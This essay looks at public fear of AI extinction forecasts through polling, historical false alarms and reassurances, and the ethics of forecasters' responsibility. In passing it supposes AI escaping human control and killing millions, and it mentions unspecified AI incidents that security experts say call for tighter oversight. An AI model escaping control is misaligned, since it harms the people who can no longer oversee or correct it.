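There is little evidence that belief "rose on cue", as the blog SmarterArticles says of the September polling. In May 2023, 61% of Americans already agreed that AI threatened humanity, according to Business Insider. That Reuters/Ipsos poll surveyed 4,415 adults, according to Gizmodo's *70% of Trump Voters Think AI Threatens Humanity, Poll Finds*. In October 2025, 53% told YouGov that AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity. These questions differ from POLITICO's and from each other, so going from 61% to 53% to 63% doesn't show that belief fell and then rose. Our World in Data notes that comparable long-run data on opinions about AI are rare.

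The political divide over whether AI threatens humanity seems to have reversed since 2023. That year, 70% of Trump voters saw a threat to humanity, compared with 60% of Biden voters. In the POLITICO poll, 70% of Harris voters and 60% of Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* offers a more direct comparison. Since 2023, the share of liberals concerned about AI ending humanity has risen from 42% to 61%, while the share of conservatives has barely changed, from 45% to 44%. People on both sides could read the same forecasts, so their answers probably reflect political loyalty as well as fear.

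### Extinction, jobs and school

In a YouGov survey about technology in general, 41% of Americans were concerned that a technology would end the human race, and only 14% were very concerned. Far more were concerned about misinformation (84%), personal privacy (83%) and children's development (79%).

Jobs are a large part of the worry about AI. In March 2026, 70% of Americans expected AI to reduce job opportunities, up from 56% a year earlier (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026). Balara (2026), in *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks*, reports that 56% of voters thought AI hurt job creation and 21% thought it helped.

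Young people have also become gloomier about AI, but this began before September. By mid-2026, 55% of adults under 30 were more concerned than excited about AI, the first majority in that age group, according to Pew figures cited by SmarterArticles. Gallup (2026) also reports that young adults have grown more sceptical, including about AI's effect on jobs. Neither result measures how many of them are afraid of dying. A student who is "concerned" about AI may be worried about finding a first job or whether a degree will still be worth anything.

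Studies of "AI anxiety" can have the same problem. Wang and Wang's *Development and validation of an artificial intelligence anxiety scale* (2022), for example, covers anxiety about learning to use AI, losing jobs to it, AI being misused or malfunctioning, and humanlike robots. The scale is meant to measure unease about AI as a whole, so someone could get a high score because they dread learning new software. A study that used only the total score couldn't show how much distress comes from extinction forecasts.

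### Coping, numb or unconvinced?

In a poll of 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that a quarter of all voters held this belief without ranking AI that highly, which leaves about 2% who held it and ranked AI in their top two.

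Saying that voters "don't care" about AI goes too far. A voter who ranks it third, behind the cost of living and healthcare, still cares about it. Others may care but see no candidate who would do anything about it. Jain's own, milder explanation is that the danger stays theoretical for people until they see it affect their lives.

SmarterArticles argues more broadly that most Americans say they fear extinction but do nothing about it. Some of its evidence doesn't support this. It cites a London protest that drew about 300 people, but that took place at the end of February, about six months before the warnings. It also notes that AI was missing from a March Gallup survey of Americans' worries, but Gallup gave people a list of 16 subjects that didn't include AI.

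Still, what people tell pollsters doesn't always match what they do. One explanation is that many aren't convinced. Android Central reports that in the October 2025 survey, in which 53% thought AI was likely to destroy humanity, 60% also thought it likely to help solve problems like cancer and climate change. At least 13% must have given both answers. The two are compatible, since AI could cure cancer before destroying humanity, but for some people "somewhat likely" may mean little more than that they can imagine it happening.

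Another possibility is that people believe the forecast and are coping. Someone who accepts Evan Hubinger's figure of more than 10% within a decade, and takes it to be about 10%, still sees a 90% chance of avoiding that outcome, so it makes sense for them to keep working and saving for a pension. People can also use chatbots while believing the forecast, just as they can drive to work while worrying about the climate. The share of Americans who had never used AI tools fell from 33% to 27% in the year to March 2026, according to the Quinnipiac University Poll, but people may use AI at work because they have little choice.

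People could also believe the forecast but feel numb because the event is too large to imagine. To tell these groups apart, researchers would have to ask each person how likely they think the event is, how often they think about it, and how those thoughts feel. An unconvinced person should give a low probability. A numb person would give a high probability and report little feeling, while someone who is coping would admit to being afraid but sleep and work normally. The polls can't separate these groups because they report belief, worry and priorities for the public as a whole, and don't measure how well people are living with the forecasts.

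Some insiders seem to have acted on their fear. According to SmarterArticles, Coxon told the BBC that people building AI were "genuinely frightened", that colleagues were quietly making contingency plans, and that some had looked at rural property. This is one man's account of people he knew, given after he had left in protest, so it can't show how common such plans are. Therapists' accounts are similarly limited. They can show how fear of AI affects a patient's life in a way no poll can, but therapists meet only people who seek help, and those patients may have been anxious about other things before they heard of AI.

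### What climate anxiety can and can't tell us

Researchers have studied distress about climate change more directly. Hickman and colleagues (2021), in *Climate anxiety in children and young people and their beliefs about government responses to climate change*, surveyed 10,000 people aged 16 to 25, 1,000 in each of ten countries, including Brazil, India, Nigeria, the Philippines, Britain and the United States. Of those surveyed, 59% were very or extremely worried about climate change, and 84% were at least moderately worried. Over half agreed that "humanity is doomed", and more than 45% said their feelings about climate change negatively affected their daily lives.

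The question about daily life is the most useful part for anyone studying AI, because it goes beyond belief and worry. But answering yes isn't a diagnosis, since someone who occasionally can't concentrate after reading the news and someone who has stopped going to school could both do so.

The sample also doesn't represent all young people in the countries surveyed, because the researchers used an online panel. Respondents needed internet access and, in some countries, had to know English. Worry and effects on daily life tended to be greater in poorer countries that climate change had hit harder, so an average across the ten countries doesn't describe any one of them well.

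The survey can't show what caused the distress. Young people who thought their governments were failing them tended to be more distressed, but the survey took place only once. A sense of betrayal may cause distress, distressed people may judge governments more harshly, or something else may cause both. The survey also can't separate the effect of forecasts from that of floods and heatwaves that people have lived through.

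That last point is an important difference from AI. Nobody has lived through an AI takeover, so fear of extinction from AI has to come mostly from forecasts, films and reports of smaller incidents. Forecasts are therefore a more plausible cause of fear about AI than of fear about climate change, but this doesn't show how much fear they cause, or justify assuming that the 45% from the climate survey roughly holds for AI.

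### How to measure the distress a forecast adds

None of these polls can show that a particular forecast caused distress, because none compares similar people who did and didn't hear it. Asking people who follow AI news whether they are anxious wouldn't be enough, since anxious people may be more likely to read grim forecasts. Fabrizio Gilardi and Emma Hoes's experiment on extinction stories is better evidence, but it found more worry, which isn't necessarily clinical distress.

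A better experiment would measure people's anxiety, sleep and daily functioning, then randomly assign them to four groups. The first could read Hubinger's forecast alone, and the second could read it alongside the estimates of superforecasters and other researchers. The third could read an equally alarming story about something else, such as a pandemic, and the fourth a dull article. Researchers would repeat the measurements a day, a week and a month later. Comparing the first group with each of the others would show whether including other estimates reduces the harm, whether the AI forecast is more distressing than other alarming news, and how much distress it adds compared with a dull article.

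The experiment would probably miss some of the worst effects, because researchers would have good reason to exclude people who are already very unwell, and one article is much less exposure than months of frightening posts. A weekly survey of the same people's anxiety could partly make up for this. If one was already running on 8 September 2026, researchers could check whether anxiety rose more among people who saw the warnings than among those who didn't, though other news that week might have upset the same people.

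Any such study would have to be large. If a forecast raised the share of adults with serious anxiety from 10% to 11%, that would be more than two and a half million extra people in the United States. To have an 80% chance of detecting that rise by the usual statistical standard, researchers would need nearly 15,000 people in each group they compare. Most of the September polls had about 2,000 or fewer, so even if the pollsters had asked about anxiety before and after the warnings, they could easily have missed a rise that small.

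## What happened after earlier alarms and reassurances failed?

Nobody has measured how much distress AI forecasts cause, but some earlier failures are well documented, through records that include a manslaughter trial, insurance figures and a written apology. The four cases below show who was hurt and who answered for it. They can't show how often alarms or reassurances fail, because they are famous for having gone wrong or for a predicted disaster that didn't happen.

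### L'Aquila, 2009

From October 2008, small earthquakes shook L'Aquila, a city in central Italy. A local technician, Giampaolo Giuliani, alarmed residents by claiming that radon emissions could reveal a coming earthquake, a method seismologists don't accept. On 30 March 2009 the regional civil protection office announced that it foresaw no more shocks, but a magnitude 4.1 earthquake struck that afternoon.

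*Reflections on the L'Aquila trial and the social dimensions of disaster risk* (Imperiale and Vanclay, 2019) quotes a phone call in which Guido Bertolaso, head of Italy's Civil Protection Department, told a regional official never to issue such a statement again. He then planned his own reassurance, a meeting of leading scientists in L'Aquila as "more of a media move", where they would say that a hundred small tremors release energy and so prevent "the big one".

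This is physically wrong. Each whole step in magnitude means about 32 times as much energy, so one magnitude 6.3 earthquake releases as much as roughly 2,800 earthquakes of magnitude 4. A hundred magnitude 4 tremors would have released less than 4% of that energy.

The meeting on 31 March lasted an hour. The scientists agreed that nobody could predict earthquakes and that stronger tremors were unlikely. One of them, Franco Barberi, added that a big earthquake would come sooner or later and that the only defence was better planning and stronger buildings. But television viewers saw an interview that Bertolaso's deputy, Bernardo De Bernardinis, had given before the meeting. He said there was no danger, that the tremors were discharging energy, and that people would do better to drink a glass of Montepulciano than to worry.

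Six days later, at 3:32 a.m., a magnitude 6.3 earthquake killed 309 people. According to KQED, some survivors claimed that the reassurances had led their relatives to stay inside unsafe stone buildings instead of camping outdoors, as was the local custom.

In October 2012 a court convicted De Bernardinis and six scientists of manslaughter over 29 of the deaths and sentenced each to six years in prison. The verdict outraged scientists around the world. According to ScienceAlert, the judge, Marco Billi, faulted the seven for a "superficial, approximate and generic" analysis of the risk that failed their legal duties, and explicitly rejected the view, still common, that they were punished for failing to predict an earthquake. Physics World reports that he also blamed them for taking part uncritically in Bertolaso's "media operation".

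The appeal judges defined the fault much more narrowly in 2014. According to *Why Italian earthquake scientists were exonerated* (Cartlidge, 2015), the judges accepted the most controversial part of the case, that official reassurance had led some victims to stay indoors. But they found the legal duties too vague to support a conviction. They asked instead whether the experts had followed the science of the time, and decided the experts had. They attributed the fault to the "negligence and imprudence" of De Bernardinis, who had reassured the public before hearing from the experts.

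Even his conviction depended on evidence that particular people had acted on his words. Scientific American's *Seismologists Cleared of Manslaughter for Downplaying Quake Risk* reports that the court cleared him over 16 deaths and convicted him over the other 13. It cut his sentence to two years, which Science Media Centre's *Italy quake experts cleared of manslaughter* describes as suspended. Italy's highest court upheld his conviction and the scientists' acquittals in November 2015, according to Physics Today's *Italian scientists acquitted in L’Aquila earthquake case* (2015). A separate case against Bertolaso also ended in acquittal.

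The appeal judges saw no reason, given what scientists knew in 2009, to think the tremors had made a big earthquake more likely. Francesco Mulargia, a seismologist at the University of Bologna, told Cartlidge that this was false. He said that 99 in 100 swarms of tremors don't lead to a major earthquake, but that a swarm is still an important warning sign. If he is right, residents deciding where to sleep needed to hear that a big earthquake was unlikely but more likely than usual.

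Some families lost again in the civil courts. In one case, reported in L'Unione Sarda's *L'Aquila earthquake*, judges blamed seven dead students for "incautious conduct", denied their families compensation and ordered the families to pay almost €14,000 in legal costs.

### New Madrid, 1990

Iben Browning, a business consultant with a doctorate in zoology, forecast a 50% chance of a major earthquake near New Madrid, Missouri, around 3 December 1990. He thought unusually strong tidal forces would trigger it. The region had suffered enormous earthquakes in 1811 and 1812, so forecasting another wasn't absurd, but his figure was about 30,000 times higher than that of seismologists, who put the chance of a magnitude 7 earthquake there in any given two days at about 1 in 60,000.

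*Responses to Iben Browning's Prediction of a 1990 New Madrid, Missouri, Earthquake* (Spence, Herrmann and colleagues, US Geological Survey, 1993) is the best account of the episode. People believed Browning largely because of his supposed record. He claimed to have predicted the 1989 San Francisco earthquake, but a recording showed he had said only that there would probably be several large earthquakes "around the world" at about that time. About 110 earthquakes above magnitude 6 happen worldwide each year, or about two a week.

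David Stewart, a geophysicist who directed an earthquake centre at a Missouri university, vouched for Browning's record and urged people to take the forecast seriously. His support let reporters present a debate between two scientific camps when nearly all seismologists were on one side. In October, two newspapers revealed that Stewart had backed a psychic's earthquake prediction in the 1970s.

Individual seismologists objected early, but the official rebuttal took much longer. Robert Herrmann, who co-wrote the report, called the forecast "alarmist and irresponsible" in January 1990. In May, emergency managers asked a national council of earthquake experts to evaluate the forecast, but the council declined because it considered the forecast scientifically insignificant. Many seismologists hoped public attention would fade. The Geological Survey did not ask for a full evaluation until 20 September,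 and the council's report, which refuted the forecast point by point, came out on 18 October.

By then, belief in the forecast no longer depended on Browning's arguments. Emergency offices and shops were handing out earthquake advice, usually without mentioning that experts rejected the date. Schools kept announcing closures even after the report, many because they expected high absenteeism and their state funding depended on attendance. Parents could easily take the closures as confirmation that the danger was real.

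In Missouri alone, school closures kept up to 40,000 pupils at home on 3 December, and homeowners spent nearly $22 million to add earthquake insurance. Most people who called the region's earthquake centres were upset, and callers described fear, anxiety and panic. More than 200 news organisations sent reporters to New Madrid, a town of about 3,300 people, but the predicted earthquake did not happen.

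A day without an earthquake is only weak evidence against a 50% forecast. If you had thought Browning and the seismologists equally likely to be right, the calculation used for Clara and Dev would lower your trust in him only to about 33%. But he had also been virtually certain that a major earthquake would strike somewhere in a wide band of northern latitudes. That forecast failed outright, because no earthquake anywhere on Earth reached magnitude 6 between 25 November and 10 December.

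Stewart resigned as director of his centre but kept his teaching job. Browning died the following July. Martello reported in *Seismologists Grumble About `Quack' Quake Predictions* that seismologists blamed the news media. At least one editor, Jim Paxton of the Paducah Sun, agreed, writing that outsiders would never appreciate "the suffering we in the press and other media helped to cause".

Spence and colleagues also blame their own profession. They think people were calmer around Memphis, where the local university sent out a rebuttal with its safety advice. They admit this impression is subjective, and one of them ran the university's earthquake centre, so it is weak evidence that a faster rebuttal would have worked elsewhere.

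Some people think Browning did good by accident. The Encyclopedia of Arkansas entry *December 3, 1990* credits him with making the region more aware of earthquakes and better prepared for them. That is plausible, since the region faces a serious long-term risk and insurance bought for a bad reason still pays out. But officials could have promoted the same precautions without endorsing the date.

### Harold Camping, 2011

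Harold Camping, a Californian radio evangelist, claimed far more confidence than Browning when he said that Judgment Day would begin on 21 May 2011. Radio Survivor's *In New Statement, Harold Camping Admits Family Radio was Wrong to Predict* reports that he spoke on air with "absolute certainty". Baptist Press' *Harold Camping repents for ‘sinful’ prediction* (2012) reports that many of the campaign's advertisements said that the "Bible guarantees it".

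Some of Camping's followers arranged their lives around the date he predicted for the end of the world. NPR's religion correspondent, quoted in WGBH's *Doomsday Prophet Camping Says Predictions Were Incorrect And Sinful* (2012), said that Camping had persuaded "countless people" to give up jobs and families to spread the warning. There seems to be no actual count of these people. When the day passed, Camping announced that the world would end on 21 October instead.

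In March 2012 Harold Camping and his staff published a letter calling the claim that the Bible guaranteed his doomsday date "incorrect and sinful". They also wrote that their critics had been right, according to The Christian Post's *Harold Camping Admits Sin, Announces End to Doomsday Predictions*. Few failed forecasters admit as much. But they also argued that God had used the false warning to get people's attention, which some readers thought spoiled the apology. The apology also couldn't restore the jobs people had lost.

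His network, Family Radio, sold its three largest stations and laid off longtime staff, and its net assets fell from $135 million to $29.2 million in the four years to the end of 2011, according to Christianity Today's *Is Harold Camping's Radio Empire Nearing Its Own Apocalypse?*. The figures don't show how much of the fall the failed forecast caused.

### Do believers double down?

Many people expect believers to become more fervent when a prophecy fails. The idea comes largely from *When Prophecy Fails*, a 1956 book by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. They had infiltrated a small group around Dorothy Martin, a Chicago-area housewife who expected a great flood on 21 December 1954 and a rescue by flying saucers. According to the book, the group kept its faith when neither came and began eagerly seeking converts.

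*Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"* (Kelly, 2025) compares the book with the researchers' notes, which an archive had recently unsealed. According to the notes, the group was already seeking converts before the predicted date of the flood. It broke up afterwards, and within months Martin told a magazine that she hadn't really expected a saucer to pick her up. The researchers had also influenced events. Members revered Riecken as "Brother Henry", and on the night the prophecy failed he announced that his doubts had gone, just before Martin wrote the new message explaining why the flood had been called off.

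Kelly's evidence about the recruiting and the interference is strong because it comes from the researchers themselves. The evidence about what everyone believed later is weaker. Martin's two most important followers never formally recanted, so Kelly relies on their failure to mention the prophecy in their later writing. Martin and both followers kept believing in messages from aliens.

Other studies also contradict the book. Researchers followed a Pentecostal group and a Baha'i group through failed predictions. They found no surge of recruiting in the Pentecostal group, and the Baha'i group lost members and enthusiasm. The religion scholars J. Gordon Melton and Lorne Dawson concluded in two influential reviews that many groups survive a failed prophecy. Kelly objects that surviving groups are easier to find and study than dead ones. Kelly also says that of the five groups Melton presented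 as survivors, two collapsed at once, one lost many members and one can't be traced.

If a grim AI forecast fails, some of the people who believed it may cling to it. Others may quietly stop mentioning it, which would also leave the public record uncorrected.

### The year 2000

The year 2000 computer fault, often called Y2K, was a real defect. Many programs stored years as two digits, so in 2000 they might subtract 60 from 00 and calculate the age of someone born in 1960 as minus 60. Forecasts ranged from wrong bills to the collapse of banks and power grids. Governments and companies spent years on repairs, which are often estimated to have cost about $100 billion in the United States alone.

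The new year began with only scattered failures. One of the worst was in Sheffield, England, where a hospital computer miscalculated the ages of pregnant women and gave 154 of them wrong assessments of their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome.

People still disagree about why there was so little trouble. A US Senate committee put the words "Crisis Averted" in the title of its final report. The economist John Quiggin later argued that much of the spending was unnecessary, because countries, schools and small businesses that had done little to prepare also had few serious problems.

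This comparison is the best evidence available, but it is imperfect because places that did little often depended less on computers, and many used software that companies elsewhere had already repaired. The comparison gives good reason to think that some of the money was wasted, but it doesn't show that the danger was imaginary. Engineers could set a computer's clock forward and watch programs fail.

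A quiet outcome doesn't prove that repairs were a waste. Suppose they cost $100 billion and removed a 20% chance of $1 trillion in damage. They would have prevented $200 billion in expected damage, twice their cost, even though there was an 80% chance that nothing terrible would have happened without them.

### Confidence, correction and harm

| Case | Confidence claimed | Correction afterwards | What did the harm |
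|---|---|---|---|
| L'Aquila | "No danger" | By the courts, over more than five years | Reassurance |
| New Madrid | 50% | Official rebuttal six weeks before the date; Stewart's resignation after it | Alarm |
| Camping | Certainty | A second date, then an apology | Alarm |
| Year 2000 | From minor faults to collapse | No agreed verdict | Alarm, if the repairs were excessive |

Browning's forecast sounds the most modest in the table because he gave the earthquake he predicted only a 50% chance. It still disrupted far more lives than a crank's certain prediction usually does, since odds that high are ample reason to keep a child at home. A forecaster can overclaim enormously without claiming certainty. The same applies to AI forecasts, where "more than 10%" sounds cautious but would justify drastic action if it were well founded.

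Reassurance harmed fewer people than alarm did, but the harm to them was much worse. De Bernardinis's mistake was also natural for an official facing a frightened public and an amateur forecaster. Giuliani's method was unproven, but that didn't make L'Aquila safe. Refuting a bad argument for AI doom likewise removes one reason for fear without showing that the risk is low. President Trump's promise that "the robots will not be taking over" is as absolute as De Bernardinis's "no danger".

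### A date and a settled outcome

Browning and Camping predicted events for specific days, so everyone could see by the end of those days whether they were right. The year 2000 computer fault also had a fixed date, but people still argue over what the outcome proved. The L'Aquila reassurance had no deadline, but an earthquake proved it wrong within a week.

Most grim AI forecasts don't name a day. Evan Hubinger's forecast covers a period that runs until 2036, and the claim that everyone dies if anyone builds superintelligence has no date. This makes a panic like the one in Missouri less likely, since schools can't close for ten years. But it also means that people frightened by AI have no day after which they can relax, as the families frightened in November 1990 could in December. *AI 2027* comes closest to naming one, and if 2027 passes quietly, its title could lead to the same relief and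 ridicule on a smaller scale.

Earthquake experts could also rebut Browning with authority because they had long records of past earthquakes, had tested the idea that tides trigger them, and almost all agreed. No panel could rebut Hubinger's forecast in the same way, because AI researchers have no record of past extinctions and their estimates differ by factors of a hundred or more. A panel could still quickly correct narrower errors, such as a false claim about what a survey found.

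The Y2K bug is the closest parallel to AI risk because, unlike earthquakes, it was created by people, who could also prevent the harm. But engineers knew what the defect was, how to fix it and when it would cause failures, and they could test systems by setting the clocks forward. AI researchers don't agree on whether there is a defect, and they have no equivalent test.

Responsibility for a false reassurance about AI would also be harder to trace. The Italian judges could connect a sentence on television to people's decisions to stay indoors less than a week later. A false reassurance about AI might contribute to years of decisions by companies, voters and governments, and if those decisions led to extinction, no court would be left to determine who was responsible.

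## Who is responsible for distress when a forecast fails?

The appeal judges in the L'Aquila case asked whether the scientists had followed the science of the time, not whether events had proved them right. The public is more likely to judge forecasters by the result, so anyone who gives AI a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe can expect ridicule if none happens. That ridicule would usually be unfair, but some forecasters deserve blame when their forecasts fail, and so do some of the people who pass those forecasts on.

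### The same warning in two worlds

Imagine two forecasters, Elena and Farid, in separate but identical worlds. Each studies the evidence carefully and publishes the same article, which gives AI a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within ten years and explains why. The article keeps the same number of readers awake in both worlds. Then people in Elena's world lose control of AI and millions die, while nothing happens in Farid's. Survivors will probably call Elena a prophet, and Farid's neighbours will complain that he frightened everyone for nothing.

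Philosophers call this kind of problem moral luck, a term from Bernard Williams, who explored it with Thomas Nagel in the 1970s. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004, revised 2025) describes the widely accepted principle that we shouldn't judge two people differently if the only differences between them were beyond their control. Yet most of us blame a murderer more than someone who shot at a victim and missed.

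In *Moral Luck*, Nagel discusses a truck driver who runs over a child. If the driver was not at fault at all, he will feel terrible but has no reason to blame himself. If he had neglected to have his brakes checked, he will blame himself for the death, though he would have blamed himself only slightly for the same neglect if no child had run into the road. Nagel suggests that people in such cases seem to multiply the fault by the seriousness of the outcome. Farid's fault is zero, so he bears no blame, however many people lost sleep.

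Nagel thinks big gambles are harder to judge. Someone who leads a failed revolution may have to answer for the suffering that follows, even if the decision looked reasonable at the time. But the revolutionary needed success to justify the bloodshed, while Farid didn't need a catastrophe to justify his article, which put the chance of a safe decade at 90%. If he had also told readers to leave their jobs and join a protest camp, he would be closer to the revolutionary, because he would have asked for sacrifices that only some outcomes could justify.

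Farid's case also differs from the driver's in when the harm happens. Luck decides whether the driver hurts anyone, but Farid's readers lost sleep long before anyone knew how the decade would end, and Elena's readers lost just as much. An unusually vulnerable reader is a closer match for the child in the road. Two forecasters could publish the same careful article, and only one might have a reader who becomes too frightened to leave the house. That forecaster would have more to be sad about but would have done nothing worse than the other.

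People may blame Farid anyway because they treat a bad result as evidence of carelessness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes experiments by Markus Kneer and Edouard Machery that used pairs of scenarios differing only in the outcome. People who compared both scenarios tended to blame the two characters equally. People who saw just one blamed the character more when the outcome was worse, almost entirely because they assumed the character had been more negligent. Farid's neighbours are like the second group, since they never see Elena's world.

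Their assumption would be reasonable if Farid had been nearly certain of catastrophe, but a safe decade hardly counts against a 10% forecast. His critics are entitled to check his work, but they need to find the mistake in the work itself.

### How much evidence does a frightening claim need?

Taking care includes thinking about what will happen if you are wrong. Philosophers use the term inductive risk for the chance of error when a scientist accepts or rejects a hypothesis. *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (Rudner, 1953) compares a claim that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison with a claim that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. No amount of evidence makes either claim certain, so somebody has to decide how much is enough. The claim about the drug should require much more evidence, because a mistake could kill people.

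Some philosophers reply that scientists should leave such judgements to the people who use their results. Douglas (2000) answers in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* that people treat a scientist's statement as authoritative and act on it, so scientists share responsibility for the predictable consequences of error. This applies strongly to Evan Hubinger, since people repeated his number mainly because of his job.

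A false alarm about AI can cause distress, abandoned plans and bad laws, while false reassurance may lead to deaths. Douglas points out that a researcher using a given test can reduce false positives only by accepting more false negatives, and that reducing both takes a better test. Similarly, experts who speak up about AI at the first sign of danger will miss fewer real threats but raise more false alarms, and only better evidence would reduce both errors.

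The decision to warn depends partly on how bad a missed danger would be compared with a false alarm. Suppose that missing a real danger would be 99 times as bad as raising a false alarm, and that a warning would prevent the disaster. If p is the chance that the danger is real, the expected harm is 99 × p from staying silent and 1 − p from warning, so warning is better whenever p is above 1%.

If the warning has only a one-in-ten chance of preventing the disaster, the threshold rises to about 9%. A forecaster therefore needs a stronger case for frightening people who can do little about the danger, though this calculation leaves out the value many people place on simply knowing.

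The stakes should affect whether experts speak and how much evidence they need before making a flat statement such as "AI will kill everyone" or "AI is safe", but not the probability they give. If a forecaster believes the risk is 10% but says 30% because extinction would be so terrible, a government that combines the 30% with the number of lives at stake will count the stakes twice.

Rudner argued that scientists can't avoid the problem by reporting a probability and letting others decide what to do, because they have still accepted the hypothesis that the probability is right. His argument is partly convincing, since a forecaster has to decide when to stop checking and publish. But a wrong probability does less damage than a wrong flat statement. A reader who hears "10%" can still decide that the risk is too low to justify giving up a career, whereas "we are all going to die" gives the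 reader no odds to consider.

### Hans Jonas's defence of alarmists

The German philosopher Hans Jonas argued in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979) that technology lets people do damage on a scale they can't reliably predict, so they should give prophecies of doom priority over prophecies of bliss. *Hans Jonas's Noble 'Heuristics of Fear'* (Dinneen, 2014) quotes a passage in which Jonas wrote that people prophesy doom to prevent it, that deriding the "alarmists" when it doesn't happen would therefore be "the height of injustice", and that "to have been wrong may be their merit."

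In the 1980s scientists warned that certain industrial chemicals were destroying the ozone layer and would cause more skin cancer. *The Prophet's Paradox* (2025), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, mentions a critic who cited these warnings as an exaggerated prediction of a disaster that never happened. One reason it never happened is that governments agreed in 1987 to phase out the chemicals. The post compares this with the captain of the Titanic, who gets the blame for hitting the iceberg but would have received little credit for avoiding it.

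One objection to Jonas's defence is that any failed prophet could use it. If every disaster that fails to arrive shows that the warning worked, no alarm can have been a mistake. Harold Camping's staff offered a similar defence when they argued that God had used their false warning to get people's attention.

Jonas wrote only that being wrong "may" be a merit. The defence is sound if forecasters who use it have to point to good evidence they had when they gave the warning, and to something people then did that could have prevented the disaster. The ozone scientists can point to both. Iben Browning had no good evidence to point to, and nothing anyone did in Missouri could have stopped an earthquake.

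Farid doesn't need the defence, because he thought a safe decade was most likely. Forecasters who were certain need it most, and they will find it hardest to show that their evidence justified what they said.

Even a forecaster who deserves Jonas's defence should expect to be asked whether the warning was too strong or whether the precautions were worth their cost. Jonas objected to mockery, which is different from asking these questions.

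Jonas considered whether leaders might have to deceive people for their own good, using what Plato called a noble lie. Dinneen reads this as a warning, meant to scare people into acting before anyone resorts to tyranny or deception. Jonas also hoped that "the grim truth can also inspire". Whatever Jonas intended, a forecaster who exaggerates on purpose shouldn't be able to use his defence, because people who learn that a warning was a lie have good reason to distrust the next one, which may be true.

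### Who owes what?

Several people usually handle a forecast before it frightens anyone, and blaming one of them doesn't change how much blame the others deserve. A journalist who exaggerates a careful forecast is at fault, but the exaggeration doesn't make the forecaster careless.

Forecasters should say what they believe, what evidence they have and how much other experts disagree. If they address the general public, they should also say what people can do about the danger, or admit there is little people can do. They fail in this duty if they claim more than they believe, or frighten a large audience while withholding evidence they could safely share.

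In *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, Forlini (2026) argues that Jacob Coxon's warning is more likely to create anxiety than change. Coxon named no project that anyone could shut down, released no documents and suggested no laws. When a friend who covers the arts asked what to do about the coming apocalypse, Forlini could find no answer in Coxon's post.

The complaint about evidence is fair, although confidentiality agreements can limit what a former employee may publish. People who give warnings shouldn't all be expected to have solutions, since someone who smells gas should say so even if they can't fix the pipe. But Coxon appealed mainly to other AI researchers, who could decide whether to continue the work, and he began giving interviews the same day to a television audience that had no such choice. Forlini also credits him for giving up his Anthropic shares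 and making it easier for other insiders to speak, and she rejects the view that he did more harm than good.

Coxon probably couldn't have foreseen how far his post would spread. Fortune (2026) reports that a very similar post by Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in 2024, drew 6.1 million views, and that one by Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic in February 2026, reached about a million in two days. Coxon's had passed 150 million by the time Forlini wrote, about 25 times Leike's total. It makes sense to judge the original post by the audience he could have expected, and his later statements by the audience he knew he had.

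Campaign groups are responsible for what the people they recruit say, as well as for their own words. Genetic Literacy Project's *AI doomsday projections* (2026) describes AI safety groups recruiting content creators because they believe the rapid pace of AI development should make the public more receptive. A group that does this should make sure viewers know about the arrangement, give the creators the full range of expert estimates, and ask them to correct mistakes. Paying creators by the view without checking accuracy would clearly breach this responsibility, because the most frightening version would often earn the most.

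Groups that run online communities also have a duty to members who are struggling. A Decoder article about how belief in AI doom can trigger anxiety and depression cites messages from the chat server of PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to AI development. Such messages can't show how common the problem is, but moderators who see them should direct members to support. Using a member's despair to recruit others would be a serious failure.

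Journalists should accurately report who made a forecast, what it was conditional on and how probable they said it was, and should tell readers what other experts think. They should correct a mistake as prominently as they made it. An outlet that attributed one man's 20% estimate to another, as happened with Paul Christiano in November, would breach that duty if it knew of the error and left the story up. Hall (2026), in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, gave readers a useful sense of proportion by asking security experts about the incidents already on record, which they thought called for tighter oversight rather than panic.

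A social media platform chooses what to recommend, even though it didn't write the forecast. Its duty is to avoid promoting frightening posts merely because they hold people's attention, and to let users see less of a subject that upsets them. If a company's own research found that its software was showing anxious users more and more posts about extinction, leaving the software unchanged would be a breach. Hiding accurate warnings to keep users cheerful would also be a breach, because people need to hear about real dangers. This doesn't show that X did anything wrong with Coxon's post, which may have spread mostly because people shared it.

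Adult listeners have some responsibility too, mainly to check a forecast before passing it on or making a decision they can't easily reverse. According to The Decoder, the AI researcher François Chollet sometimes hears from people who have stopped saving for retirement, some because they are sure AI will kill them within 10 to 20 years and others because they expect it to make everyone rich. Both groups are making a risky choice, but forecasters who claim certainty can foresee that some people will believe them. It would also be wrong to expect the same caution from a child or someone in a mental health crisis.

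Adults are fully responsible for any violence they commit. Gizmodo reports that after at least one attack on the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, the company's policy chief, Chris Lehane, called some of the public conversation about AI "not necessarily responsible". Forecasters should condemn such attacks plainly, and anyone who hints that one was justified shares the blame for the next. But a sincere estimate of risk is not a call to violence. Gizmodo also notes that AI executives themselves spread warnings about the end of the world, partly as a sales tactic.

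### Companies that warn about their own products

AI companies are unusual because they employ many of the forecasters and also build the technology. They should let staff describe the danger truthfully and release evidence that outsiders can check. A company breaches these duties if it threatens a researcher for speaking honestly, or if it issues alarming statements but keeps the supporting tests secret without a good reason.

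AI companies' responsibility as builders goes further. If an engineer correctly tells a town that a chemical plant has a 10% chance of exploding, the plant's owners are mainly to blame for the fear that follows, because they created the danger she described. On this view, AI companies bear most of the responsibility for distress caused by truthful warnings about their products, whether the warnings come from critics, former employees or the companies themselves.

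The argument depends on the warning being accurate. If the plant is perfectly safe, the engineer, not the owners, frightened people. Since experts disagree about the size of the risk from AI, they will also disagree about how much of the distress to blame on the companies. But a company that publicly says its technology could kill everyone can hardly call the fear baseless.

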